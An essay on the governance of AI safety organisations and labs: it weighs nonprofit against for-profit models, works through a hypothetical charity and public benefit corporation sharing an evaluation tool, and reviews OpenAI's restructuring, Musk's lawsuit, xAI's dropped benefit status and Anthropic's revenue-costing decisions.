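Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people in AI safety, thinks founders should try a nonprofit first. Donors may misjudge what is useful, but they usually want to improve the world, while customers mostly want to improve their own lives right away. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, Woods argues that nonprofits "slightly distort" a founder's incentives and for-profits "massively distort" them, so extra money may only help an organisation go faster in the wrong direction. Woods makes an exception for founders already turned down by the few large donors.

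Supporters of for-profit work reply that donations are too scarce. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric Ho (2023) argued that a company's growth does not depend on donors, and that companies can attract people who would not join a charity. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* adds that customers can give feedback within days, while a nonprofit may wait 3 to 12 months between funding rounds.

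Quick feedback is valuable only if it measures the right thing. A customer can tell whether a safety test is fast and easy to use, but probably not whether it would catch a model that was deliberately hiding a dangerous ability.

Manifund also weighs the loss of tax-deductible donations. With the deduction, a donor who pays 37% tax can give about 59% more at the same personal cost. Manifund thinks this matters far less than an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold. That chance would make the organisation 90% larger on average, which outweighs the tax break, but by less than Manifund suggests. The comparison also assumes that the larger organisation would do equally useful work, which Woods disputes.

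Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has made some of the best arguments on both sides. In a comment on Ho's post, he described how a company might start by testing the most advanced models, find that many more customers use ordinary ones, and gradually move towards the easier money, with each step easy to justify at the time. A reader replied that such worries assume the founders have other funding, and many don't.

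By January 2026 Hobbhahn had become more optimistic about some safety products. Hobbhahn argues in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that such products are a good idea only if what customers want is close enough to what reduces extreme risks. Hobbhahn thinks this is now plausible for tools that monitor AI agents, because ordinary users have begun to encounter mild versions of the failures that safety researchers predicted. One reader objected that good monitors would also make AI more profitable to deploy, which could speed up its development. Hobbhahn accepted that monitors might make commercial AI more capable but thought the risk was low.

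Apollo has not obviously drifted so far. In November 2026 it described a pilot in which six evaluators worked with OpenAI for four months, covering training, testing and internal use of OpenAI's models, with public reports. Hobbhahn feared a company would abandon this kind of work. But less than a year has passed since the change, and Apollo planned to keep using donations for some of its research.

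Even Manifund would keep some work in nonprofits, including research for publication and watchdogs that would otherwise take money from the labs they watch. A tool for testing AI models doesn't fit neatly into either a nonprofit or a for-profit, because labs will pay for it but the public also needs it to be used by people the labs don't pay. This is a good reason to use two organisations.

### The two organisations and their contracts

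In this hypothetical example, a US charity and a Delaware public benefit corporation share a tool for testing AI models, which consists of test methods and product code. The methods are the scenarios that testers give a model, the procedures for running them and the rules for scoring the answers. The code is the software that runs the tests on a customer's systems and reports the results.

- The charity owns the methods, including later versions that the company's staff write, and licenses the company to use them for paid work.
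- The company owns the product code. It gives the charity a free, permanent licence, which the charity can pass on to public-interest auditors. These are universities, nonprofits and government bodies that take no money from the developer they are testing.
- Investors put in $10 million for 60% of the company, and their total return stops at 20 times that, or $200 million. The charity holds 15% and the staff hold 25%.
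- Everyone shares profits and sale proceeds in proportion to their holdings until the investors reach their cap. The charity then receives whatever the investors would have received above it.

The contracts matter more here than the PBC form. Weiss notes that there are no reported Delaware lawsuits to enforce a PBC's social mission. But a recent addition to Delaware law expressly lets a company contract with a shareholder to require someone's consent before the company takes specified actions. As a shareholder, the charity could use such a contract, although courts have yet to settle the limits of these contracts.

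At the price the investors paid, the whole company is worth $16.7 million and the charity's 15% is worth $2.5 million. If the company is paying for the methods licence with those shares, an independent valuer should check that the licence isn't worth much more than the shares. If it is, the company should also pay a royalty, because a charity may not subsidise private investors.

### Who gets what in a sale

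| Sale price | Investors | Charity | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $7.2 million | $1.8 million | $3 million |
| $150 million | $90 million | $22.5 million | $37.5 million |
| $333 million | $200 million | $50 million | $83 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $550 million | $250 million |

The cap starts to bind at about $333 million, when the investors' 60% share reaches $200 million. At $1 billion, that share would be worth $600 million without a cap. With the cap, the investors receive $200 million, and the other $400 million goes to the charity on top of its own $150 million.

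Investors in a young company usually get much less than 60% of it for their first investment, so the large stake helps compensate them for the cap. An uncapped 20% stake would also pay $200 million at a price of $1 billion. The capped 60% stake pays more than the uncapped one at any lower price and less at any higher price.

The investors lose money in the $12 million sale. Venture investors normally ask to get their money back before anyone else is paid, and the charity could agree to this at little cost. With that agreement, the investors would take $10 million from the sale, and the charity would receive $0.75 million instead of $1.8 million. In a sale above $16.7 million, the investors would do better by taking their 60%, so the agreement would make no difference.

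The cap also changes who gains from a higher price. Above $333 million, each extra dollar brings the charity 75 cents, the staff 25 cents and the investors nothing. The investors would therefore prefer a guaranteed $340 million now to a good chance of $1 billion later. The charity gains the most from a very high bid, even though it is supposed to protect the tool's independence.

### A lab offers to buy the company

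Suppose a large AI lab offers $1 billion. The lab wants the tool for its own models, but outside auditors use the same tests to check those models. A lab that has the scenarios can train its models to pass them, even by accident, and the results would then tell outsiders much less. The methods licence decides what happens next:

> This licence ends if a company that develops AI models, or an affiliate of one, gains control of the licensee by any means, unless the charity has agreed in writing beforehand.

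Without the charity's agreement, the lab would be buying software to run tests it had no right to use. The charity can refuse or set conditions, such as requiring that a separate team hold the scenarios and that auditors keep receiving new versions of the code.

If the contract only forbade the company to assign the licence, a lab could still gain control of the licence by buying the company's shares. The contract should also stop the company from sharing the methods with a lab. Otherwise a lab could get them without taking control of the company, by paying for a licence and hiring the staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

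Investors may worry about giving anyone else power over a sale. Weiss points out that venture investors normally want some control over when and how they can sell, and may pay less for their shares without it. This clause is therefore fairly narrow. The investors could still sell to a cybersecurity or accounting firm without asking the charity, as long as the buyer does not develop AI models.

The definition of the sale price needs just as much care, because the lab could offer less for the shares and spend the difference on awards to staff who agree to stay.

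| How the lab spends $1 billion | Investors | Charity | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it on shares | $200 million | $550 million | $250 million |
| $350 million on shares, $650 million on staff awards | $200 million | $62.5 million | $737.5 million |

The investors receive $200 million either way, so they have no financial reason to object. If the contract caps returns but does not define the sale price, $487.5 million can move from the charity to the staff. A stronger contract would count any payment to staff beyond normal pay for their future work as part of the sale price.

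The charity's directors might reasonably agree to sell for $550 million, which would pay for a great deal of safety research. The charity would still own the methods and could license them to another company if the lab broke its promises, but it would need to write scenarios that the lab had not seen.

### The company runs out of money

Now suppose the company spends its $10 million, owes $3 million to lenders and suppliers, and files for bankruptcy. A buyer offers $1 million for the product code. The creditors take the full $1 million, so the charity's shares are worthless and the profit cap is irrelevant.

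The charity keeps the methods because the company never owned them. The creditors would struggle to sell the company's right to use them, since the buyer of a non-exclusive licence usually needs the owner's consent. The charity could offer the buyer a new licence or start again with another company. If the charity had sold the methods to the company at the outset, the creditors could normally sell them, possibly to an AI lab. A charity that sells its IP to a company, as Ought did, takes this risk unless the contract lets it get the technology back.

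The auditors' access depends on how the company worded its promise. A weaker draft might read:

> The company will make its code available free of charge to public-interest auditors.

The weaker arrangement only commits the company to grant licences in the future. If the company goes bankrupt, it can usually abandon that promise, and an auditor who asked for the code a year later would have no right to it. Under the stronger arrangement, the charity already has a licence that it can pass on. US bankruptcy law lets the charity keep that licence, so new auditors can still get the code from it. But the charity should follow the bankruptcy case and object if a buyer asks to buy the code free of existing licences, because some courts treat silence as consent.

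The charity also needs an up-to-date copy of the code, so the company should send one with every release. Someone then has to keep the software working as AI models change. If one engineer costs $200,000 a year, a reserve of $400,000 would give the charity two years to find a new partner.

### A customer demands exclusive use

An exclusive contract can be tempting. Suppose the company earns $8 million a year from ten customers, and one of them, a large lab, offers $20 million a year if the company stops serving the lab's competitors.

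The company has a non-exclusive licence to the methods, so it can't guarantee that nobody else will use them. But it could simply agree not to sell to anyone else, and it needs no exclusive rights to do that. The licence therefore has to cover the company's own behaviour:

> The company will offer the tool to every AI developer on comparable terms, and will not agree with any customer to refuse or delay service to another.

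If the company breaks this promise, the charity can end its licence and appoint another company. A weaker draft would give the company an exclusive licence for all paid work without setting rules for how it must treat customers. The lab could then secure sole commercial access to the tool through a contract with the company alone, and the charity could not appoint a second provider. Universities could still test for free, but competing labs could not buy the test, even if their models were dangerous.

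Investors can reasonably want an exclusive licence, because otherwise the charity could give a competitor the same methods. A reasonable compromise would make the company the only paid provider for five years, and end this exclusivity early if it no longer served every developer. The contract should then expressly forbid the company to transfer the licence, since courts are less consistent about whether exclusive licences can move to a new owner without consent. The company could still sell some exclusive work, such as a private scenario based on a customer's own product.

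If turning down the lab's deal reduced distributable profits by $10 million a year, the investors would lose $6 million a year, the staff $2.5 million and the charity $1.5 million. The founders should therefore make sure investors accept this clause before they invest, when no particular contract is at stake.

### What the structure costs to run

The charity and the company need separate lawyers, separate accounts and someone to keep track of the licences. Most of these costs don't shrink with the size of the company. If the initial legal work and valuation cost $200,000, that would be 2% of a $10 million investment but 20% of a $1 million one. A team of two with a small grant may do better with a simple charity until it has a product that someone wants to buy.

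Under US tax law, a charity that gets most of its money from one donor may count as a private foundation. Such a foundation and its insiders together usually can't own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if outsiders control the company. This charity owns 15% and the staff own 25%, so if enough staff count as insiders, the charity and its insiders could exceed either limit with their combined stake.

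Royalties are normally tax-free for a charity, but they can become taxable if the charity owns more than half of the company paying them, measured by votes or by value. Because the charity here has a claim on the surplus as well as its 15% stake, its interest would be worth more than half of the company at any price above $800 million. The founders should ask a tax adviser about this before they sign anything.

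Directors who sit on both boards can have large personal conflicts of interest. A founder who owned 8% of the company and also sat on the charity's board would receive $80 million from the $1 billion sale. That founder should not vote as a charity director on the sale, the licence or an exclusive contract. The charity could follow Ought's example and leave such decisions to directors with no interest in the company. It would also need at least one technical adviser of its own, because those directors would otherwise have to ask the company's staff whether a lab's promises were adequate.

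The structure will put off some investors. Weiss says venture investors expect most of their companies to disappoint, so they look for investments that could each repay an entire fund. If a single fund provided the whole $10 million, the cap would let it earn $200 million. That could repay a $200 million fund in full but only a fifth of a $1 billion fund, so this design suits small funds better.

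Investors seem to mind the PBC form much less. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, someone at the safety startup Fulcrum Research said no investor had seemed to care about its PBC status when it raised its first round. Apollo was offered more money than it needed, even with a board seat reserved for a mission director. But neither Apollo nor Ought announced a profit cap, so these examples don't show that investors would accept one. OpenAI's later investors made their money conditional on removing its caps.

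A founder who can't raise money on these terms should give up the cap before weakening the licences. The cap brings the charity extra money only if the company sells for more than about $333 million or pays out that much in profits, which very few startups manage. The licences also protect the charity in a small sale, a bankruptcy or an ordinary negotiation with a customer.

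## Changing the structure later

OpenAI's founders chose a charity in 2015 and were doubting the choice within about two years. In 2018 Elon Musk emailed the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) reported that the email came up at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then OpenAI had restructured twice, the second time after more than a year of scrutiny by attorneys general. Musk's lab, xAI, left its first structure by amending its charter.

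### What ties a charity's assets to its purpose

A company's shareholders can agree to almost anything that doesn't cheat its creditors. If they all want to give the company's code to a friend, they may, because the loss is theirs. A charity has no owners who could consent to this. Its beneficiaries can't meet and vote either, least of all when they are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's. The law therefore limits what directors may do with the property:

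- Property given for a charitable purpose stays bound to it, even if the directors change their minds or the charity's legal form.
- A charity can sell or license its property, but only for a fair price, and the same purpose then binds the proceeds.
- Insiders may draw reasonable pay, but may not take a share of the charity's income or assets.
- State attorneys general can investigate, and can sue directors who break these rules.

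Federal tax law adds penalties for insiders. Suppose a director buys software worth $10 million from a charity for $6 million. The director must return the $4 million difference and pay a 25% tax on it, or $1 million. If the director doesn't return the money in time, the tax authority can demand another 200%, or $8 million.

Latsonas traces the role of attorneys general to English common law, under which the Crown oversaw the public interest. More than one state can supervise the same charity. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but California also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) relies on that power.

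Blue Cross of California set a precedent for what OpenAI later tried to do. In 1993 the health insurer, then a nonprofit, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary and at first proposed to give the public very little in return. The business was still bound by the charity's purpose, however, and after regulators objected, Blue Cross endowed two health foundations with more than $3 billion.

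### The 2019 transfer

In 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authority that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Three years later it wanted to use that property in a business that investors would fund. According to OpenAI's tax return for 2020, the nonprofit gave the new capped-profit partnership an exclusive licence to the intellectual property it had developed so far. In exchange it received a limited partner's interest "with a value commensurate with the contribution", which entitled it to a share of the returns but gave it no role in management. The nonprofit controlled the partnership separately, through a company that acted as general partner.

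The licence was consistent with the 2016 statement, because the nonprofit still owned what it had licensed. But an exclusive licence usually bars even the owner from using the technology, and this one covered only existing technology. OpenAI's return for 2019 shows that the nonprofit employed 125 people that year. Once the researchers worked for the partnership, their inventions would normally have belonged to it. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and the models behind ChatGPT came later. Within a few years the technology the nonprofit had licensed was out of date, so its most valuable assets were its financial interest and its control.

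The nonprofit's officers and a minority of its directors held direct or indirect interests in the partnership, so a committee of directors without such interests made the major decisions. Ought later took a similar precaution. The nonprofit had no written joint-venture policy, though it reported taking extensive steps to protect its tax exemption, according to the text of the return on the website Siviq. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) argue that OpenAI designed the structure to put its charitable purposes first, but that this still depended on the board's oversight.

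Whether the nonprofit got a fair price in the 2019 transfer depends on what people could reasonably have expected at the time. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft were then "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims, so a low valuation would not have been suspicious in itself. The nonprofit also had some protection against a price that later looked too low, because it would receive all profits above the investors' caps. That protection makes the transfer easier to defend than it looks in hindsight, and it made the later removal of the caps a bigger concession.

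### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares, hired its own staff and paid for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI was under pressure to move quickly because investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new structure.

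Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review on 9 October, after news of the plan became public. Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, then published an open letter asking her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. Other former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit urging the court to take the limits of the nonprofit form seriously. Meta, a competitor with its own interest in the outcome, also asked California to intervene.

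Much of the opposition was about control rather than price. These critics considered a fair price necessary but not enough. A charity that runs a hospital can sell the building and still serve its purpose by spending the money on clinics. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and controlling a leading lab was probably its best way to do that. Even $30 billion in grants could not restore its power to stop that lab from releasing a dangerous model.

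OpenAI argued that its mission needed far more capital than the old structure could attract. Controlling a lab that had run out of money would do little for humanity. This is a good argument for changing how investors get paid, but a weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control, because OpenAI later raised $122 billion with the nonprofit still appointing the board.

### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which would have given them control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Musk's lawyers had told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped the conversion and kept the charity's assets off the market.

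Musk's $97.4 billion bid was awkward for OpenAI even if he never expected to win. Reports in January had put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. After refusing Musk's offer, the board would struggle to convince two attorneys general that less than a third of that amount was fair.

The offer from Musk's group was some evidence of what control of OpenAI might sell for, though nobody tested whether the group could pay. A charity's directors don't have to accept the highest bid, since their duty is to the charity's purpose, and they could reasonably refuse to hand OpenAI to the owner of a competing lab.

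OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $340 billion at the time. At that valuation, Musk's offer equalled about 29% of the company, and the rumoured $30 billion about 9%. The nonprofit eventually received 26% and kept the right to appoint the board. Musk's bid may have contributed to this outcome, but the attorneys general were pushing in the same direction, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

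According to a Financial Times report cited by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights in response to the bid. These rights would have made a hostile takeover harder, whether or not the nonprofit used them for its mission. Not For Private Gain points out that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal mainly to the company, its power over board seats chiefly protects those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

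### Pricing technology and control without a market

An attorney general judging whether a price is fair usually hires a valuer. The valuer can estimate what it would cost to rebuild the technology, what royalties an owner avoids paying, or what the technology might earn under different scenarios. The figures below are invented, for a young lab with one promising model. "Discounted at 25%" means that the valuer reduces future money by that rate for each year until it is due, partly to allow for the risk that it never arrives.

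| Method | Assumptions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rebuilding | 100 researchers for two years at $300,000 a year each, plus $10 million of computing | $70 million |
| Royalties saved | 10% of revenue of $100 million, $200 million and $300 million over three years, discounted at 25% | $36 million |
| Chance of a huge success | 2% chance of $100 billion in ten years, discounted at 25% | $215 million |

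All three methods are respectable, but the highest valuation is six times the lowest. The last figure is also very sensitive to its assumptions, and rises to $771 million if the valuer decides that the 2% already accounts for most of the risk and discounts at 10% instead. A buyer who wants a low price will favour the royalty method, which ignores most of what makes an AI lab valuable.

A charity can avoid some of this argument by taking part of its price later. If the charity thinks the chance of a huge success is 10% and the buyer thinks it is 1%, they are unlikely to agree on a sum today, but they can agree that the charity gets more if the success happens. OpenAI's profit caps gave its nonprofit this kind of claim, and the warrant that partly replaced that claim works similarly.

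Control is harder to price than technology. Buyers of listed companies often pay 20% to 40% more than the market price, and valuers treat this premium as a rough measure of what control is worth. A 30% premium on $340 billion would be $102 billion, close to Musk's bid. But buyers pay the premium because they expect to run the company more profitably, while a mission body may want control so that it can turn down profitable but dangerous projects. If its control lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the public would gain $100 billion on average, but no buyer would pay anything for that. A control premium can therefore indicate what the charity could get for its control, but it is a poor measure of what the public would lose.

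The capped interests had to be valued too. OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a limited share of profits. *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the caps and grant sizes are not public, and discusses how hard such units are to value. To see why the exchange rate matters, suppose an ordinary share will be worth either $50 or $400, with equal odds, and a unit pays the same but never more than $200. The share is worth $225 on average and the unit $125. If the company swaps one unit for one share, the holder gains $100 on average at the expense of whoever was entitled to the money above the cap, which at OpenAI was the nonprofit.

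### The reversal and the two states' terms

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to employees that Latsonas quotes, Altman wrote, "This is not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler." That description helped OpenAI, because a charity that sells nothing doesn't have to show it got a good price. But the nonprofit was still exchanging its claim on profits above the caps for shares, so the value of both mattered. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser.

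Talks over the details lasted until late October. Neither state formally approved the recapitalisation, but each agreed not to object to it, on conditions that Not For Private Gain counts as 20 concessions. Several protect the nonprofit's safety committee, its access to the company's technology and its power to appoint the board. Others help the attorneys general check whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments.

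California must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its other special rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Suppose a buyer offers to take over the company in 2028 and the Foundation wants to accept. If the Foundation sends the notice at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it counts as arriving on Monday. If the notice leaves out a material fact, such as the price, it doesn't count. The attorney general can hire experts to study the deal at the Foundation's expense, which matters because few state offices can easily afford specialists in AI companies.

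But this is a right to notice, not a veto. An attorney general who opposed the sale would have to either persuade the Foundation to drop it or go to court. Three weeks is also little time, given that Delaware's review of the recapitalisation took more than a year.

None of the four triggers covers a licence such as Microsoft's, which lets another company run OpenAI's models for years, unless it also changes who controls OpenAI. California's attorney general might still hear about such a licence, because senior company staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's strategy committee twice a year. A founder or regulator drafting similar terms should add large transfers and licences of the technology to the triggers.

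California's promise not to object also has conditions. The state relied on OpenAI's assurances, including that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit, and can reconsider if OpenAI left out important facts. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Some terms are less demanding. For example, directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on whom they owe loyalty to, but the company's own compliance chief helps provide it.

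### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He first sued in February 2024, dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. Donors usually can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, so his lawyers argued that the gifts had created a charitable trust, an arrangement in which the recipient holds property on agreed terms, and that OpenAI had broken those terms by pursuing profit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes how they presented this argument to the jury.

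The court came closest to judging that theory in March 2025, when Musk asked it to block the restructuring before trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. But she offered an early trial because she thought an unlawful conversion could seriously harm the public.

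The Grunin Center reports that in April 2026, before the trial, Musk gave up seeking money for himself. He instead asked the court to return the gains to the charity, remove Altman and president Greg Brockman from their posts, and unwind the recapitalisation. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) puts those gains at more than $130 billion. If he had won everything, one donor would have undone a settlement that two attorneys general had negotiated. OpenAI had asked those attorneys general to investigate Musk for anti-competitive behaviour.

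OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts came with no promise to remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it. It also called two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. They testified, among other things, that it had created around $200 billion of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That bears on whether the charity gained overall, but it doesn't settle whether insiders took more than they should have, since a charity can grow richer and still be underpaid.

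The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued too late. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, they unanimously decided that he had. Their verdict was only advisory, because Musk was asking for remedies that a judge decides, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

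| Question | Outcome by August 2026 | Ruling on the merits? |
|---|---|---|
| Did Musk's gifts create a charitable trust? | "A toss-up" in March 2025 | No, only a preliminary view |
| Did OpenAI breach such a trust? | Musk sued too late | No |
| Did OpenAI's leaders enrich themselves unjustly? | Musk sued too late | No |
| Did Microsoft help with a breach? | The jury did not reach it | No |
| Did Musk's own conduct count against him? | The jury did not reach it | No |
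| Did OpenAI and Microsoft break competition law? | Still before the court | Not yet |

The time limits depended on the claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for harm that Musk could sue over. Such limits make it hard for a donor to decide when to sue if a charity changes in stages. In 2019 OpenAI could say that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors' returns were capped, so a lawsuit might have looked premature. By the time OpenAI was about to remove the cap, a court could find that the donor had known about the for-profit business for years.

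Musk promised to appeal, but had not formally done so by August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the case. Parties normally can't appeal until a judge has dealt with the whole lawsuit, and the competition claims were still open. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once, and the judge had not granted one. (His company xAI did go to the appeals court that summer, but in a different case, about trade secrets.)

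An appeal would be difficult. Whether Musk sued too late is largely a question of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, Fortune (2026) reported. The unusual use of an advisory jury might help his lawyers. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which would have to review the judge's own decision.

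The judge also sent the parties to mediation over all remaining disputes. She expressed doubts about the competition claims because competition in AI is fierce. The second phase is therefore unlikely to resolve the charity question.

An attorney general could still sue over the events of 2019. The ruling concerned what Musk knew and when, and California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable property. In the memorandum, the state also reserved all its rights. But it has just negotiated a settlement, so it has little reason to reopen the matter unless new facts come out. Future donors would do well to put their conditions in writing when they make the gift, including who can enforce them and what happens to the money if the charity changes form.

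### xAI's exit

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. The company amended its charter to become an ordinary corporation in May 2024, about ten weeks after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change went largely unnoticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

xAI could do this because it had never been a charity. It had shareholders who owned everything and could agree to change the purpose. No part of its property belonged to the public, so it didn't need a valuer or have to pay a foundation, and no attorney general had a charity's interests to defend. Nevada law generally requires two-thirds of the votes to drop benefit status, a higher bar than Delaware's simple majority, but this offers little protection when the founder and a few friendly investors hold most of the shares.

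| | OpenAI's nonprofit | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Its directors, with two attorneys general able to sue | Its board and shareholders |
| What it had to pay for | The nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps | Nothing |
| Time from first plan to completion | At least a year | Unknown, but nobody outside had to review it |
| What outsiders learned | Conditions, published by both states | A filing that few people noticed |

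xAI had not taken charitable gifts or a tax exemption in exchange for its promise, so nobody had paid for the commitment it dropped. Its employees and customers may have relied on the public-benefit label, but they had no legal claim to it.

A lab that starts as a PBC is much freer to adapt than one that starts as a charity, but anyone who trusts its stated purpose is relying on the current shareholders. Outsiders can believe a charity's promise, but changing course may take the lab years and a large part of its value. A founder who expects to need billions of dollars should probably put the business in a company from the start and give the mission body contractual rights, rather than build the technology inside a charity and move it later.

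### Whether the public lost or gained

Critics of the new structure and defenders of the attorneys general often compare it with different baselines. Not For Private Gain compared it with both the old structure and the December 2024 plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
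| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers over safety and the board |
| What can attorneys general supervise? | The nonprofit's management of the whole business | Almost nothing the company does | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Would OpenAI stop competing and help a safer project that was close to AGI? | Yes, under its charter | The plan did not mention it | Yes, under its charter, but the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the promise |

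The public clearly lost a protection it had under the 2019 structure. OpenAI had promised that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not have covered it. The company can now sell AGI like any other product unless the nonprofit intervenes over safety. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss" and considers the whole restructuring contrary to the charity's mission. It also notes that other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. While the Foundation holds 26% of the votes, that would take about 90% of the remaining shares, so the risk is small for now but grows as the Foundation's stake shrinks.

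The attorneys general won a great deal compared with the December 2024 plan. The same critics call the result a "substantial improvement" because the nonprofit kept powers it would otherwise have lost completely. Some of the new duties are also much easier to enforce than the old ones. Under the 2019 structure, an attorney general would have had to prove that directors had neglected a mission as broad as benefiting humanity. Now, if OpenAI fails to publish its annual report or to give notice of a change of control, the state can cite the paragraph it violated.

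OpenAI's board never used its claim to AGI, and a board that could not keep Altman out after firing him would have struggled to take AGI away from investors and staff. But the claim probably helped the nonprofit get its 26% stake, and the nonprofit can't bargain with it again now that it has given it up.

The new terms depend on the attorneys general much as the old ones depended on the board. "We are not shy to go into the courtroom," Jennings said when the deal closed. The Grunin Center warns that such offices have limited capacity, and the people who negotiated the terms will eventually leave. A later attorney general with other priorities could let the quarterly meetings become a formality, and the public would have few ways to find out.

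## Checking whether the structure changes what a lab does

A charter shows who could overrule a lab's managers, but not whether they would. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, recalls that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. A reviewer therefore needs to look at a lab's decisions, especially those where its mission conflicted with making money. Publishing a safety test because customers like it is useful, but it doesn't show that the lab's structure made a difference, since any sensible company would have done the same.

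Five questions help to show whether the structure affected a decision.

| Question | Evidence that helps | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did mission and money really conflict? | An estimate of the lost revenue, made at the time | An announcement that calls the decision principled |
| Who could have intervened? | The charter, contracts and directors on that date | The structure as it stands today |
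| Did they know enough to intervene? | Board papers, minutes or testimony | A right to ask for information |
| Did they act? | A plan that changed after they objected | A statement of support afterwards |
| What did an ordinary company do? | A rival without a mission body that faced the same choice | The rival's published principles |

Unless a reviewer compares the lab with an ordinary company, they may credit a trust or charity with something that the law, the market or the founders' own views would have produced anyway.

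### Two decisions that cost Anthropic money

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies operated. The Financial Times reported that an executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $5 billion, so $200 million would have been about 4% of it.

Anthropic gave national security as its reason, and it did lose revenue. But it also had a commercial interest in keeping its models away from Chinese competitors, who might train their own models on Claude's answers. OpenAI and Google already kept their models off the Chinese market, although Anthropic's ownership rule went further. The case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue, but it only weakly supports the claim that the company's structure made it do so.

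Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms in February 2026 is a better test, because OpenAI accepted a similar contract. The direct cost was probably small. OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites a figure of $33.2 billion for what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, and $200 million would be about 0.6% of that. The larger danger was that the government's supply chain designation would deter other customers.

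Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not to military work in general. Mukunda notes that the company's systems had reportedly helped capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably doesn't explain the refusal, because it gained its board majority several weeks later. Anthropic's PBC status probably doesn't either, because OpenAI was also a PBC. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's founders ran the company and had strong opinions about these uses.

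Google, an ordinary company, has also turned down military work. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025 without needing any outside body's approval.

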